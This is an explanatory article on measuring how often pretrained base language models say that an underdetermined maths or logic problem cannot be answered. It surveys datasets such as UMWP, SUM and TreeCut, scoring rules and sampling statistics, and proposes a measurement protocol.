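# How often pretrained language models say that a problem cannot be answered

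## What does it mean for a pretrained model to abstain on an underdetermined problem?

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. People use these models to solve maths and logic problems, some of which do not contain enough information to determine an answer. For example, a word problem may leave out a price, or a set of premises may leave the conclusion open. A good response points out the gap, but models often give a definite answer anyway. Most research on this failure concerns finished assistants and "reasoning models", which developers train in several more stages after the model has learned to predict text. How often a model points out the gap before those later stages depends on what the first stage produces and on what counts as pointing out a gap.

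### How a base model produces text

*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) defines a base model as one that has had pretraining and nothing after it. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model web pages, textbooks, papers and code, and adjusts it to give the highest possible probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. Some developers finish with a "mid-training" stage on a smaller, cleaner collection, often with a lot of maths or code, and the result still counts as a base model.

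To produce text, the software runs the same prediction forward. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Researchers call this sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and at T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives 60% to one number, 35% to another and 5% to the word "Cannot". At temperature 1, five responses in a hundred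 begin with "Cannot". At 0.5 about one in two hundred does, and at 0 none do. A model's abstention rate therefore depends on the temperature and the prompt.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a prompt that ends "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:". A base model may well continue with "Paris", because text in this format usually gives the answer next. It may also repeat the question, add a second one, or write both sides of a conversation, since its training text contains all of these and has no single predominant way of responding to a reader.

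Chan and colleagues conclude from this that a base model's output need not be an attempt at a correct answer. Textbooks print wrong answers in order to explain the mistakes, and they found such passages in a public pretraining corpus, including one that explains a common error in applying supply and demand. A base model that continues a quiz question with a wrong option, and then with an account of why the option is wrong, has predicted that kind of page well. By the same reasoning, "there is not enough information" is, from a base model, a likely continuation of the prompt, and may not result from any check of the premises. This seems right about what one can infer from a single response, but it is less of a problem for measuring how often a model abstains. The share of samples that abstain is a well-defined property of the model and the prompt, whatever produces it, and later training acts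 on that property.

### What later training adds, and two uses of "base"

Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, usually comes next. The model trains on instructions paired with good responses, still by next-token prediction, but only the response tokens count towards the training loss. Special markers separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and the text after the assistant's marker always carries out the instruction, so the marker becomes a cue for that kind of text. Preference optimisation then takes a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt and shifts probability towards the preferred one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples complete responses (rollouts), a program checks each final answer, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The order is not fixed. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement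 learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and many groups have since used the same method.

Papers on reinforcement learning often use "base" for whatever model a run starts from, even one that has already had instruction tuning. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) state this convention in *Honesty Is a Race*: "We call the model that RL starts from the base". Their abstention experiment starts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. *Absolute Zero* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among its "specialized base model variants". *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the behaviour of a "base" model, but its two starting points, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, are reasoning models with extensive post-training. "Starting checkpoint" is a safer name for the model at the beginning of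 a run, because "base model" can then be kept for a pretrained model with no post-training.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that instruction tuning on data that includes refusals makes models abstain more, sometimes too much. The abstention rate of an instruction-tuned starting checkpoint may therefore reflect what its developer put into the tuning data and be weak evidence about pretraining.

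Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 competition maths questions without a template, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response was in the form of an answer or just continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so they called it "a nearly pure base model". The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen developers pretrained on questions joined to their answers, which would make these models resemble fine-tuned ones from the start. If this hypothesis is right, abstention rates measured in Qwen2.5 base models may not hold for base models in general, which matters because much of the experimental work uses Qwen2.5.

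### When a problem is underdetermined

Gu and colleagues write F(c, q) for the set of answers that a context c supports for a question q. They call a problem answerable when F has exactly one member, and under-specified otherwise. Because under-specified problems include those with no possible answer, underdetermination needs a narrower definition. A problem is underdetermined when the stated information is consistent with at least two different answers, so none of them follows from it.

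In logic, a conclusion is underdetermined when neither it nor its negation follows from the premises. The premises could all be true with the conclusion either true or false. *FOLIO* (2022), a dataset of short stories with translations into first-order logic, labels such conclusions "Unknown" and others "True" or "False". In *LeanReasoner* (2024), a model answers "Unknown" when it can prove neither the statement nor its negation. For first-order logic the two tests agree in principle, but a model that fails to find an existing proof will also answer "Unknown".

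The premises "All A are B" and "Some B are C" do not determine the answer to "Are some A C?", and two objects, 0 and 1, are enough to show this.

| A | B | C | All A are B | Some B are C | Some A are C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | true | true (object 1) | **false** |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | true | true (object 0) | **true** |

When C contains only object 1, the arrangement is a countermodel, which *LogicSkills* (2026), a test of formal reasoning, defines as one where every premise is true and the conclusion is false. A countermodel by itself proves only that the conclusion does not follow, which would also be the case if the premises refuted it. Moving C to object 0 and changing nothing else proves that "No A are C" does not follow either. The problem uses letters to keep out background knowledge. If the terms were "poodles", "dogs" and "black things", most people would say yes because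 of poodles they have seen.

Experiments on syllogisms often ask for any conclusion that relates A to C, instead of asking whether a given conclusion follows. The correct response to this pair of premises is then "nothing follows", the wording used in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023). This is a broader claim than "Unknown", which applies only to one proposed conclusion.

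In maths, a problem is underdetermined when more than one value of the quantity in question satisfies all the conditions. A problem can still have a single answer when other quantities are unknown. For example, if x + y = 10, we can't determine x, but we know that 2x + 2y is 20.

A worked case comes from Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, who prompted the model o3-mini to edit competition problems until no answer followed. In the original problem, consecutive positive integers starting with 1 stand on a blackboard, somebody erases one of them, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. Which number is gone? The answer is 7. The edit removes the starting point, and then at least these two solutions fit:

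- The numbers run from 1 to 69 and add up to 2,415. Erasing 7 leaves 2,408 spread over 68 numbers, an average of 35 7/17.
- The numbers run from 27 to 44 and add up to 639. Erasing 37 leaves 602 spread over 17 numbers, again an average of 35 7/17.

Further algebra gives two more answers, 21 (from the run 18 to 52) and 40 (from the run 10 to 61), and no others. With four possible answers, the problem is underdetermined, just as it would be with infinitely many.

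### What underdetermination is not

A contradictory problem has conditions that nothing can satisfy, such as an even number equal to 7. In logic, this is nearly the opposite of an underdetermined problem, because contradictory premises entail both the conclusion and its negation rather than neither. Datasets of "unanswerable" maths problems frequently mix the two. Shi and colleagues allow five kinds of edit, including deleting a key condition, which tends to leave several answers, and adding conditions that conflict with real-world logic, which may leave none. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) draws 1,000 problems from the same dataset, so it also mixes the two kinds. A model might flag an obvious contradiction but fill in a missing number without comment, so a single rate over both kinds is hard to interpret.

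Questions about unknown facts also differ from underdetermined problems. Nobody can answer "Where are all aliens located?", an item in one of the test sets that Shi and colleagues use, because humans don't know, and reasoning from the wording would not produce two consistent solutions. A question about an obscure birthday does have an answer, but the model may not have learned it.

Hard problems can still be answerable. Bottman and Oblomkov train their model on grade-school maths problems that all have reference answers, and they give a fixed reward for "I don't know". Before training, the model is right about 70% of the time when it answers. A drift towards "I don't know" is a failure in that experiment because the problems have solutions, but the same response to the edited blackboard problem would be correct.

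Wen and colleagues define abstention broadly, as any refusal to answer a query, so an assistant that declines to explain how to make a weapon is also abstaining. In their framework, a system abstains if any of three scores falls below its threshold: the answerability of the query, the model's confidence in its response, or the fit with human values. Underdetermination concerns only answerability. That score depends on the question alone, so it is the same for weak and strong models.

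### Abstention, confabulation and invitation

A model abstains on an underdetermined problem when it responds that the answer is unknown or that the stated information does not settle it. It confabulates when it gives a definite answer that the information does not support. Many papers call this "hallucination", a word that also covers false statements of fact.

Shi and colleagues print two responses to the edited blackboard problem, from one model after two different courses of reinforcement learning. One response assumes without justification that there were 18 numbers and concludes that the erased number is 37. Although 37 meets every stated condition, the response is a confabulation because it presents 37 as the answer when other combinations also fit. The other response ends with "I don't know", on the mistaken ground that infinitely many combinations fit. Only four do, but the response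 is still an abstention.

Some responses are harder to classify. Wen and colleagues count a response that disclaims an answer and then guesses one as partial abstention. Gu and colleagues describe reasoning models that identify a missing premise midway but still give a definite final answer, which they treat as a failure to abstain. Anyone measuring an abstention rate needs a scoring rule for such cases. Base models can also neither answer nor abstain, and instead continue the text with another exercise or a forum thread. A base model's confabulation rate therefore cannot be calculated by subtracting its abstention rate from 100%.

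Classifying an abstention depends as much on the prompt as on the response. Abstention is spontaneous if nothing in the prompt mentions, permits or demonstrates it, and invited if an instruction permits it, a list of options includes it, or a worked example shows it. Shi and colleagues invite it by adding to every question an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model does not know the answer. The prompts in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* and *LeanReasoner* also include instructions on when to abstain. Any prompt that lists *FOLIO*'s three labels invites abstention too, because it is one of the options.

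In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three assistant models logic questions whose correct label was always True or False, then asked again with "Unknown" as an extra option. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, though it was never correct. So when a prompt invites abstention, some of the abstention has nothing to do with missing information, and measuring how much requires running the same prompt on answerable problems. This is a reason to keep invited and uninvited abstention separate. A prompt that doesn't invite abstention isn't necessarily neutral either. A standard instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box doesn't mention abstention, but it presupposes that there is an answer.

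### Why the rate before reinforcement learning matters

Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model samples. Shi and colleagues, for example, give a reward of 1 for refusing an unanswerable problem and 0 for anything else, so if no rollout refuses, every rollout earns 0 and training has no refusals to reinforce. Liu and colleagues make the general point that reinforcement learning gets no signal from a model that cannot sample even one correct answer, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limits of standard RLVR to the same problem. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current RLVR mostly preserves, and seldom enlarges, the set of questions that a model could already solve at least once in a fixed number of samples. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports an exception, in which staged training took Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507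 from no full solution in 128 attempts per problem to a complete solution of one family of puzzles. The starting checkpoint was an instruct model and the task was not abstention, but the result shows that a measured rate of zero does not prove that training must fail. With ordinary sampling and no such staging, the outcome depends on how small the rate is compared with the number of rollouts that a run's budget allows.

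## How is the abstention rate measured?

Measuring an abstention rate requires a set of problems that really are underdetermined, a rule for deciding which responses count as abstentions, and enough samples to estimate a rate that may be well below 1%. Researchers developed most existing methods on instruction-tuned models, and several can give misleading results on base models unless adapted.

### How researchers build the problems

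Researchers usually make an underdetermined problem by taking one with a known answer and altering it so that the answer can no longer be determined. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024) did this by hand in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*. Their dataset, UMWP, has 2,600 unanswerable questions and 2,600 answerable ones, and draws on four collections of school word problems. About two thirds of the answerable questions come from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school problems. Two annotators edited the originals, and an edited question entered the dataset only if all three volunteers who checked it judged it unanswerable.

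| Flaw | Share | Example (shortened) | Logical status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key information missing | 32% | Samanta has 8 more points than Mark, who has 50% more than Eric. What is their total? | Underdetermined: 4e + 8 for any score e of Eric's |
| Ambiguous key information | 49% | Nadine has more than 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones. How many in all? | Underdetermined |
| Unrealistic conditions | 11% | Faye puts pencils into −14 rows of 11. How many pencils? | No possible answer |
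| Unrelated object | 4% | Brittany, Alex and Jamy share 600 marbles. How many does Johnson have? | Underdetermined, though it looks like a wrong name |
| Question missing | 5% | Baker made 13 cakes, sold 91 and bought 154. How many? | No clear question |

By these shares, about 85% of the unanswerable half is underdetermined in the strict sense. Some of the ambiguous items are subtle. In one, Baker makes 61 pastries and 167 cakes and sells 108 items altogether, and the question is how many cakes remain. Any number from 59 to 120 fits. A model that subtracts 108 from 167 gets 59, which is possible but unsupported. Other edits produce contradictions, such as a request for one even number that equals 247. Anyone interested in underdetermination therefore has to select items by category and then check them, because an item can have two flaws. (Nobody can sell 91 of 13 cakes.)

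Some doubt about the labels remains even when three volunteers agree. Sun and colleagues list as a hallucination one model's answer to a question about how far Molly rides if she rides 3 miles a day from her thirteenth birthday until she turns 16. The model assumed 365 days in a year and answered 3,285 miles. The exact answer is 3,285 or 3,288, depending on whether a leap day falls in those three years, but most teachers would accept 3,285.

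Shi and colleagues used o3-mini to edit the problems in SUM, the dataset that contains the blackboard problem. The original problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems. The five kinds of edit follow UMWP's categories, and the model chose one that suited each problem or declined if none did. The researchers instructed it to avoid giveaway words such as "unspecified" and "missing", and to try to solve the edited problem and edit it again if it succeeded.

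Checking such edits takes somebody who can do olympiad maths, so two of the authors reviewed 300 random samples from each of two candidate generators. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits valid, against 66.78% of GPT-4o's, many of which were still answerable or broken in an obvious way. The reviewers' agreement, as measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.519. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

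If both reviewers passed about 87% of the items, they would agree on about 77% by chance. A kappa of 0.519 would then mean that they gave the same verdict on about 89%. They would have differed on roughly one item in nine before discussing them, which is a lot for what is supposed to be a logical property.

The SUM test set has 246 verified items. Since 246 is 86.93% of 283, o3-mini probably produced 283 usable edits from the 300 samples. If unreviewed SUM items have the same error rate, a model with perfect judgement would abstain on only about 87% of them.

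Even some of the printed examples are arguably answerable. One edit to a polynomial problem swaps the end points of two lists, so that the list 1, 4, 7, … supposedly ends at 3n − 1, which cannot be one of its terms. Taken literally, the conditions are inconsistent, but a sensible reader might correct the misprint and solve the problem. Another edit states that a clock's hands form an angle at 2:15 and asks for "the previous angle", to which many people would answer 22.5 degrees.

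GSM8K-Abstain removes much more of each problem. It is part of *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 20 datasets on when models should decline to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues searched GSM8K for problems with some context before the final question, kept each original as a control, and made a copy with everything before the question deleted. A problem about the price of five bagels might become "How much money does she have left?" Most of these copies must be underdetermined, but the gap is far easier to notice than one missing price. A copy can also remain answerable if the final sentence contains its own numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped a different dataset, of web search questions, after finding that many were still answerable without their context.

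For a base model, the source of the problems matters as well. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model may have seen the original during pretraining and may supply the missing number from memory. Ouyang (2025), in *TreeCut*, gives contamination of this kind as a reason to generate fresh problems. In TreeCut, a program invents prices for food items and links them in a chain. For example, a burger costs 14 dollars, 3 scrambled eggs cost 4 dollars less than 2 burgers, and a BLT sandwich costs 13 dollars less than 3 scrambled eggs. An egg therefore costs 8 dollars and the sandwich 11. The program then deletes one link between the known price and the price in question. Without the statement about eggs and burgers, all that remains is

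sandwich = 3 × egg − 13

which allows 11 dollars (with eggs at 8), 14 dollars (with eggs at 9) and many other prices. The problem is underdetermined by construction and needs no reviewer. The drawback is that the text is repetitive and artificial, and may resemble little that a base model saw in pretraining.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) takes GSM8K questions with two or three numerical conditions and deletes one condition at random. For simpler school problems, it pairs the body of one problem with the question of another, which gives a result similar to UMWP's unrelated objects. For competition problems, the paper reports that it was hard to write any such rule before human evaluation.

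Anyone can test an item from any source by writing down two solutions with different answers, as with the blackboard problem. This takes about a minute for a school problem and would have settled many disagreements over SUM.

### Matching fixed phrases

The simplest scoring rule is an exact match. Shi and colleagues count a refusal when the model's final boxed answer is "I don't know", the phrase given in their instruction. The rule is easy to run and reproduce. It also matches the reward in their reinforcement learning runs, so it measures the share of responses that training would reinforce. But it only works for invited abstention, because a model has little reason to box that phrase unless the prompt mentions it. A response that explains why several numbers fit but doesn't box the phrase counts as a failure to refuse.

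Base models can also produce the opposite error. If a model gives a number and then repeats the instruction, the last box in its output contains the instruction's "I don't know", and a script that reads only the last box will count an abstention.

Sun and colleagues used a looser rule. A sentence-similarity model compared short stretches of the response with 24 phrases, such as "We are not given enough information", and any similarity of at least 0.75 counted as abstention. They also counted responses containing an algebraic expression, assuming that a model answering with a formula in x may have noticed that a quantity is unknown. They compared these scores with the judgements of five annotators on 520 questions. For Llama-7b, a base model, kappa was 0.702 with the phrases alone and 0.757 with the algebra rule added. The prompt, which was just "Q:", the question and "A:", did not invite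 abstention. This is one of the few checks of a scoring rule on base-model output, so it is relevant here despite its age.

Sun and colleagues also checked the full dataset by hand and found 68 unrelated responses from Llama-7b, or 1.31%. This suggests that outright rambling was rare, but it doesn't show how often the model answered and then went on to a new question. The algebra rule can also fail, because a response can write "3x + 2x = 10" in its working and still finish with a definite number. One of the hallucinations printed in the paper does this in a problem about a piece of yarn in five unequal parts, which the model treats as equal.

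The choice of scoring rule can substantially change the measured abstention rate, as a study outside maths shows. Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, tested models on questions about stereotypes, some with too little context to support an answer. On the ambiguous questions about age, Mistral 7B recognised that context was missing 6.82% of the time by exact match and 18.22% of the time when GPT-4o-mini judged sample responses. For models without reasoning training, Kabra and colleagues scored only the first sentence. This excludes later rambling, but in a maths problem it would miss an abstention at the end of step-by-step working, where one would expect it.

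### Using a language model as the judge

People can express uncertainty in too many ways for any list of phrases to cover, so Kirichenko and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read each response and answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it abstained. To test this judge, they labelled 300 responses by hand, used half to adjust the judge and kept the other half for the final test. The judge agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. Of the responses it flagged, 86% were abstentions (a precision of 0.86), and it caught 83% of all abstentions (a recall of 0.83).

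An accuracy of 88% is good enough for comparing models that abstain on half of the questions, but not for measuring rare abstentions. The three figures imply that about 40% of the test responses were abstentions and that the judge wrongly flagged about 9% of the rest. At that rate, a model that never abstained would appear to abstain 9% of the time. This error rate is probably too high, because Kirichenko and colleagues deliberately included responses that an earlier judge had misclassified. Still, if the true abstention rate is 1%, wrongly flagging only 2% of the other responses would bring the measured rate to nearly 3%.

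They also tested GPT-4o as the judge, with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.77. By the same arithmetic, it falsely flagged only about 2%. They chose the smaller model because its overall accuracy was similar and it cost less, which was reasonable for their purpose. For a base model that seldom abstains, the more precise judge is better, because missing a quarter of the few real abstentions distorts the measured rate less than adding a larger number of false ones.

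The validation also covers the wrong kind of output for our purpose. All 300 responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and the questions came from the general-domain datasets, not the maths ones. Kirichenko and colleagues nevertheless applied the judge to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, with up to 4,000 tokens per response. It is easy to construct base-model responses that a yes-or-no judge might get wrong:

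- The response repeats the question and stops. It neither answers nor abstains, but the judge has to pick one. It might even take the repeated question for a request for clarification, which its prompt counts as abstention.
- The response gives a number, then starts a new exercise and says that the new one has no answer. The abstention is real but belongs to another problem.
- The response discusses the topic, or drifts into a forum thread in which one person is unsure. Somebody in the text expresses uncertainty, but not as an answer to the question.

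Nobody knows how often each of these fools the judge without labelling base-model responses by hand. The 88% figure can't simply carry over.

A more direct problem is that the prompt contains not only the question and the response but also the reference answers and the true label for whether the question calls for abstention. The prompt warns that these may be noisy, but a judge that relies on the label will tend to count an unclear response as an abstention when the question is unanswerable and as an answer when the question is answerable. This would raise the measured abstention rate and lower the false abstention rate, making a model look better at telling the two kinds of problem apart. Base models produce many unclear responses, so this bias could affect them more. Leaving the label out of the prompt would be an easy fix.

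The benchmark defines abstention broadly, including caveats, partial answers and remarks about a flaw in the question. A response that notes a missing price, assumes 3 dollars and computes a total could easily count.

### Finer classes of response

The Missing-Premise Benchmark (MPB) avoids forcing such responses into a yes or a no. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, built it from 274 maths, logic and real-world problems that three experts verified, though some have conflicting premises where others have missing ones. GPT-5 sorts each response into one of five classes. Here they are with invented responses to the problem about Samanta, Mark and Eric:

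| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent hallucination | A definite answer that rests on invented information, without saying so | "They have 68 points." |
| Explicit assumption | A definite answer that states the unsupported assumption | "Assuming Eric has 10 points, the total is 48." |
| Abstention | Identifies the gap and declines to give a definite answer | "We can't tell without Eric's score." |
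| Conditional formulation | A formula with a variable for the missing information | "4e + 8, where e is Eric's score." |
| Active elicitation | A question that asks for the missing information | "How many points does Eric have?" |

Responses that give the formula or ask the user the question take the gap into account, but an exact match on "I don't know" would miss them. Tong and colleagues average the classes into a Behavior Score that rates asking highest and silent hallucination lowest. Reinforcement learning with only answerable problems lowered the Behavior Score of a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B checkpoint on UMWP from 33.53 to 8.84, while a simpler "I don't know" score rose slightly, from 72.57 to 74.11.

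For base models, the scheme needs a sixth class for text that neither answers the problem nor addresses the missing information. It is also doubtful whether a base model's questions count as active elicitation. An assistant that writes "How many points does Eric have?" to a user is requesting information, but a base model may just be writing the next question on a worksheet.

### Reading the probability of a label

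Researchers can also compute the probability of an abstaining answer without sampling. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", the software multiplies the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens in "unknown". This can detect an answer with a probability of one in a million, which would take millions of samples to observe.

The abstention rate is hard to measure because the model divides its probability among many ways of saying that a problem cannot be answered. Suppose that after "Answer:" it gives 2% to "unknown", 1% to "uncertain", 3% to "cannot be determined" and 1% to "not enough information". The combined probability is 7%, but a researcher who checks only "unknown" reports 2%. Adding up the probabilities of such phrases gives a lower limit on the probability of abstaining at that point, provided that no phrase is the beginning of another. Checking only the first token doesn't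 work, because "not" may also begin "not true" or "not necessarily".

Comparing a short list of labels also distorts the rate, because it ignores the probability of all other text. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 20%, "False" 10% and "Unknown" 2%, with the remaining 68% going to other text. Among the three labels, "Unknown" has 2/32 of the probability, or about 6%, but the model would write it as its next word only 2% of the time. Label probabilities also describe only an immediate answer. If the model writes out some reasoning first, its chance of abstaining depends on what it wrote, so one has to sample the reasoning anyway.

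### Matched controls and the false abstention rate

Running the same prompt on answerable problems gives the false abstention rate. Sun and colleagues give an example of a false abstention. Jack receives 3 emails in the afternoon, 6 in the morning and some more in the evening, for a total of 10. The answer is 1 email in the evening, but Llama-2-70b-chat replied that it could not determine the number, apparently because of the word "some".

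The best control for an edited problem is its original, since the two share their topic, length and most of their wording. Ouyang tested instruction-tuned models with a prompt that told them to point out insufficient conditions. On problems with the longest chains of prices, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made up an answer to 93% of the underdetermined ones, so it abstained on at most 7%. It also wrongly reported missing information in 10% of the answerable counterparts, so the 7% is no evidence that it noticed anything missing. GPT-4o recognised 39% of the same underdetermined problems and wrongly abstained on 2% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions did depend on whether information was missing.

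The two rates should appear separately. Sun and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. When half of the problems are answerable, it works out as

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

where r is the abstention rate and f the false abstention rate. A model with r = 25% and f = 0 scores 0.4. So does a model with r = 40% and f = 60%, which abstains more on the problems that it should answer. A program that always prints "unknown" scores 0.67. Published F1 scores on UMWP therefore don't reveal a model's abstention rate. (Human volunteers averaged 93.16% on a sample of 200 questions, so even careful readers don't match all the labels.)

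### How many samples, and how to draw them

Sampling settings can remove rare abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.8 with a "top-p" of 0.95, which means that at each step the software keeps only enough of the most likely tokens to cover 95% of the probability. In the earlier example, "Cannot" has a probability of 5% and the two numbers cover the other 95%, so no response would begin with "Cannot" under these settings. Shi and colleagues drew their training rollouts at temperature 1 with a top-p of 1, which discards no tokens. Measuring how often a model would abstain in a training run therefore requires using that run's settings.

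It also helps to sample each problem several times, because the average abstention rate doesn't show how abstentions are spread across problems. A model that abstains in 1% of its responses to 100 problems could have a 1% chance of abstaining on every problem, or it could always abstain on one problem and never on the other 99. One response per problem can't distinguish these cases. With 16 responses per problem, the first case gives at least one abstention on about 15 problems (since 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15), while the second still gives abstentions on only one.

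The usual standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is good enough for rates that aren't close to zero. Ouyang generated 100 problems per setting, so a rate near 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points. GPT-4o's worst rate of invented answers is 61% in one version of the paper and 64% in the abstract of another, a difference of less than one standard error.

The formula breaks down when nobody observes any abstentions, because it then gives an error of zero. In that case one can ask how high the true rate p could be without making the result surprising. If the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no abstention in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

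p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model never abstains in 300 samples, its true abstention rate could still be as high as about 1%. With 3,000 samples, that limit falls to about 0.1%. If the model abstains exactly once in n samples, the upper limit is about 4.7/n. A published refusal rate of 0.00 on SUM's 246 test items could mean one refusal, since 1/246 is about 0.004, which rounds to 0.00. If each item was sampled once, the true rate could then be nearly 2%.

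Ten samples on each of 300 problems bound the average rate on those problems at 0.1%, but they don't guarantee the same bound for new problems of the same kind. If one problem in 200 always triggers an abstention and the others never do, a set of 300 has a fair chance of containing none of the problems that do, and more samples on that set won't reveal any abstentions. The safe bound for new problems depends on the number of problems tested, so it is again 3/300, or 1%.

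### A protocol for one base model

The following design would give a usable baseline for a single model, such as the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It requires 12,000 responses, which take little compute to generate with a model of that size, and perhaps a few days of human reading.

1. **Collect 300 underdetermined problems and their 300 answerable originals.** Take 150 from UMWP's missing and ambiguous categories and generate 150 with TreeCut's method, so that half of the set can't have appeared in the pretraining data. For each UMWP item, write down two sets of values that satisfy the conditions and give different answers, and drop the item if that is impossible. Keep contradictory problems in a separate set, if at all.
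2. **Use two prompts and never pool their results.** One is the plain "Q: … A:" form, for spontaneous abstention. The other adds a single sentence that permits "I don't know", for invited abstention. Run both on the originals too.
3. **Draw ten samples per problem and prompt,** at temperature 1 and a top-p of 1, with room for at least 1,000 tokens. This gives 3,000 responses for each combination of prompt and problem type. Save the full text.
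4. **Cut each response where a new question begins,** and score only what comes before. Keep the rule mechanical (for instance, cut at the next "Q:" at the start of a line) and apply it to every response.
5. **Sort the responses into six classes,** MPB's five and "no answer". Use a judge with high precision. Show it the question and the shortened response, but neither the reference answer nor the label.
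6. **Read every response that the judge places in a class other than silent hallucination or "no answer",** in random order and without knowing which problems are answerable. Then read 300 of the remaining responses for each combination. If none of those 300 is a missed abstention, the judge missed fewer than about 1% of that group. This could still be 30 responses in 3,000, so a search for Sun and colleagues' 24 phrases across the full set is worth adding.
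7. **Report the counts for all six classes, along with the number of problems that had at least one abstention.** Give the abstention rate as a share of all samples, and separately as a share of the responses that either answer or abstain. If 900 of 3,000 responses never get to an answer and 21 abstain, the first figure is 0.7% and the second is 1%.
8. **Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole problems.** Draw 300 problem pairs at random with replacement, recompute the difference between the abstention rate and the false abstention rate, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval to report. If there are no abstentions at all, use the 3/n bound.

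Suppose the plain prompt yields 12 abstentions in 3,000 responses to underdetermined problems and 10 in 3,000 responses to the originals. The abstention rate is 0.4%, so reinforcement learning would have some abstentions to reinforce, but there is no sign that the model abstains because information is missing. If the originals yielded no abstentions and the 12 were spread over ten problems, the rate would be the same, but the evidence that the model abstains because information is missing would be much stronger.

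## How often do base models abstain on underdetermined maths problems?

Published abstention rates for base models range from near zero to almost half. The low rates come from Qwen2.5 models whose prompts permitted "I don't know", and the high rates from Llama 3.1 models whose prompts mostly didn't. Judging by the prompts alone, one would expect the opposite. None of the studies was designed to measure how often base models abstain spontaneously on maths problems, so each answers the question only in part.

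| | Shi and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | LLaMA and Llama 2, several sizes |
| Prompt | Permits "I don't know" | The question as plain text | Three versions, one without an invitation |
| What counts as abstention | The exact phrase in the final box | Whatever a yes-or-no judge accepts, including caveats | A phrase close to one of 24, or an algebraic expression |
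| Questions | 600 from UMWP, 246 from SUM, 1,032 factual | 20 datasets, three of them maths | All 5,200 in UMWP |
| Result | Average between 0 and 0.2 | Average of 0.44 (8B) and 0.49 (70B) | F1 scores, higher for larger models |

### Qwen2.5, with permission to say "I don't know"

Shi and colleagues measured refusals in the two Qwen2.5 base models and in two instruction-tuned ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before reinforcement learning, all four had average refusal rates between 0 and 0.2. The only starting rate the paper's text gives for an individual test set is 0.30, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP.

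The averages mix maths with general knowledge, because one of the three test sets, SelfAware, consists of unanswerable factual questions, but they still put some limits on the maths rates. If the three sets count equally, an average of at most 0.2 means that the three rates add up to at most 0.6. Shi and colleagues also report that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered every model's refusal rate on every set, so each rate was higher before training than after it. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still refused 16% of the SelfAware questions after training, so its rates on the two maths sets, UMWP and SUM, added up to less than 0.44 before training, and their average was between 0 and 0.22. For Qwen2.5-7B, which ended at 0.01 on all three sets, the same reasoning gives a range from about 0.01 to 0.30.

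These limits are rough because the paper's descriptions of its averages don't always match its results table. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on data with no unanswerable problems, the text gives around 0.2 to 0.25, but the table gives 0.00, 0.01 and 0.00 on the three sets.

The rates almost certainly describe invited abstention, because Shi and colleagues describe no separate test prompt without the "I don't know" instruction.

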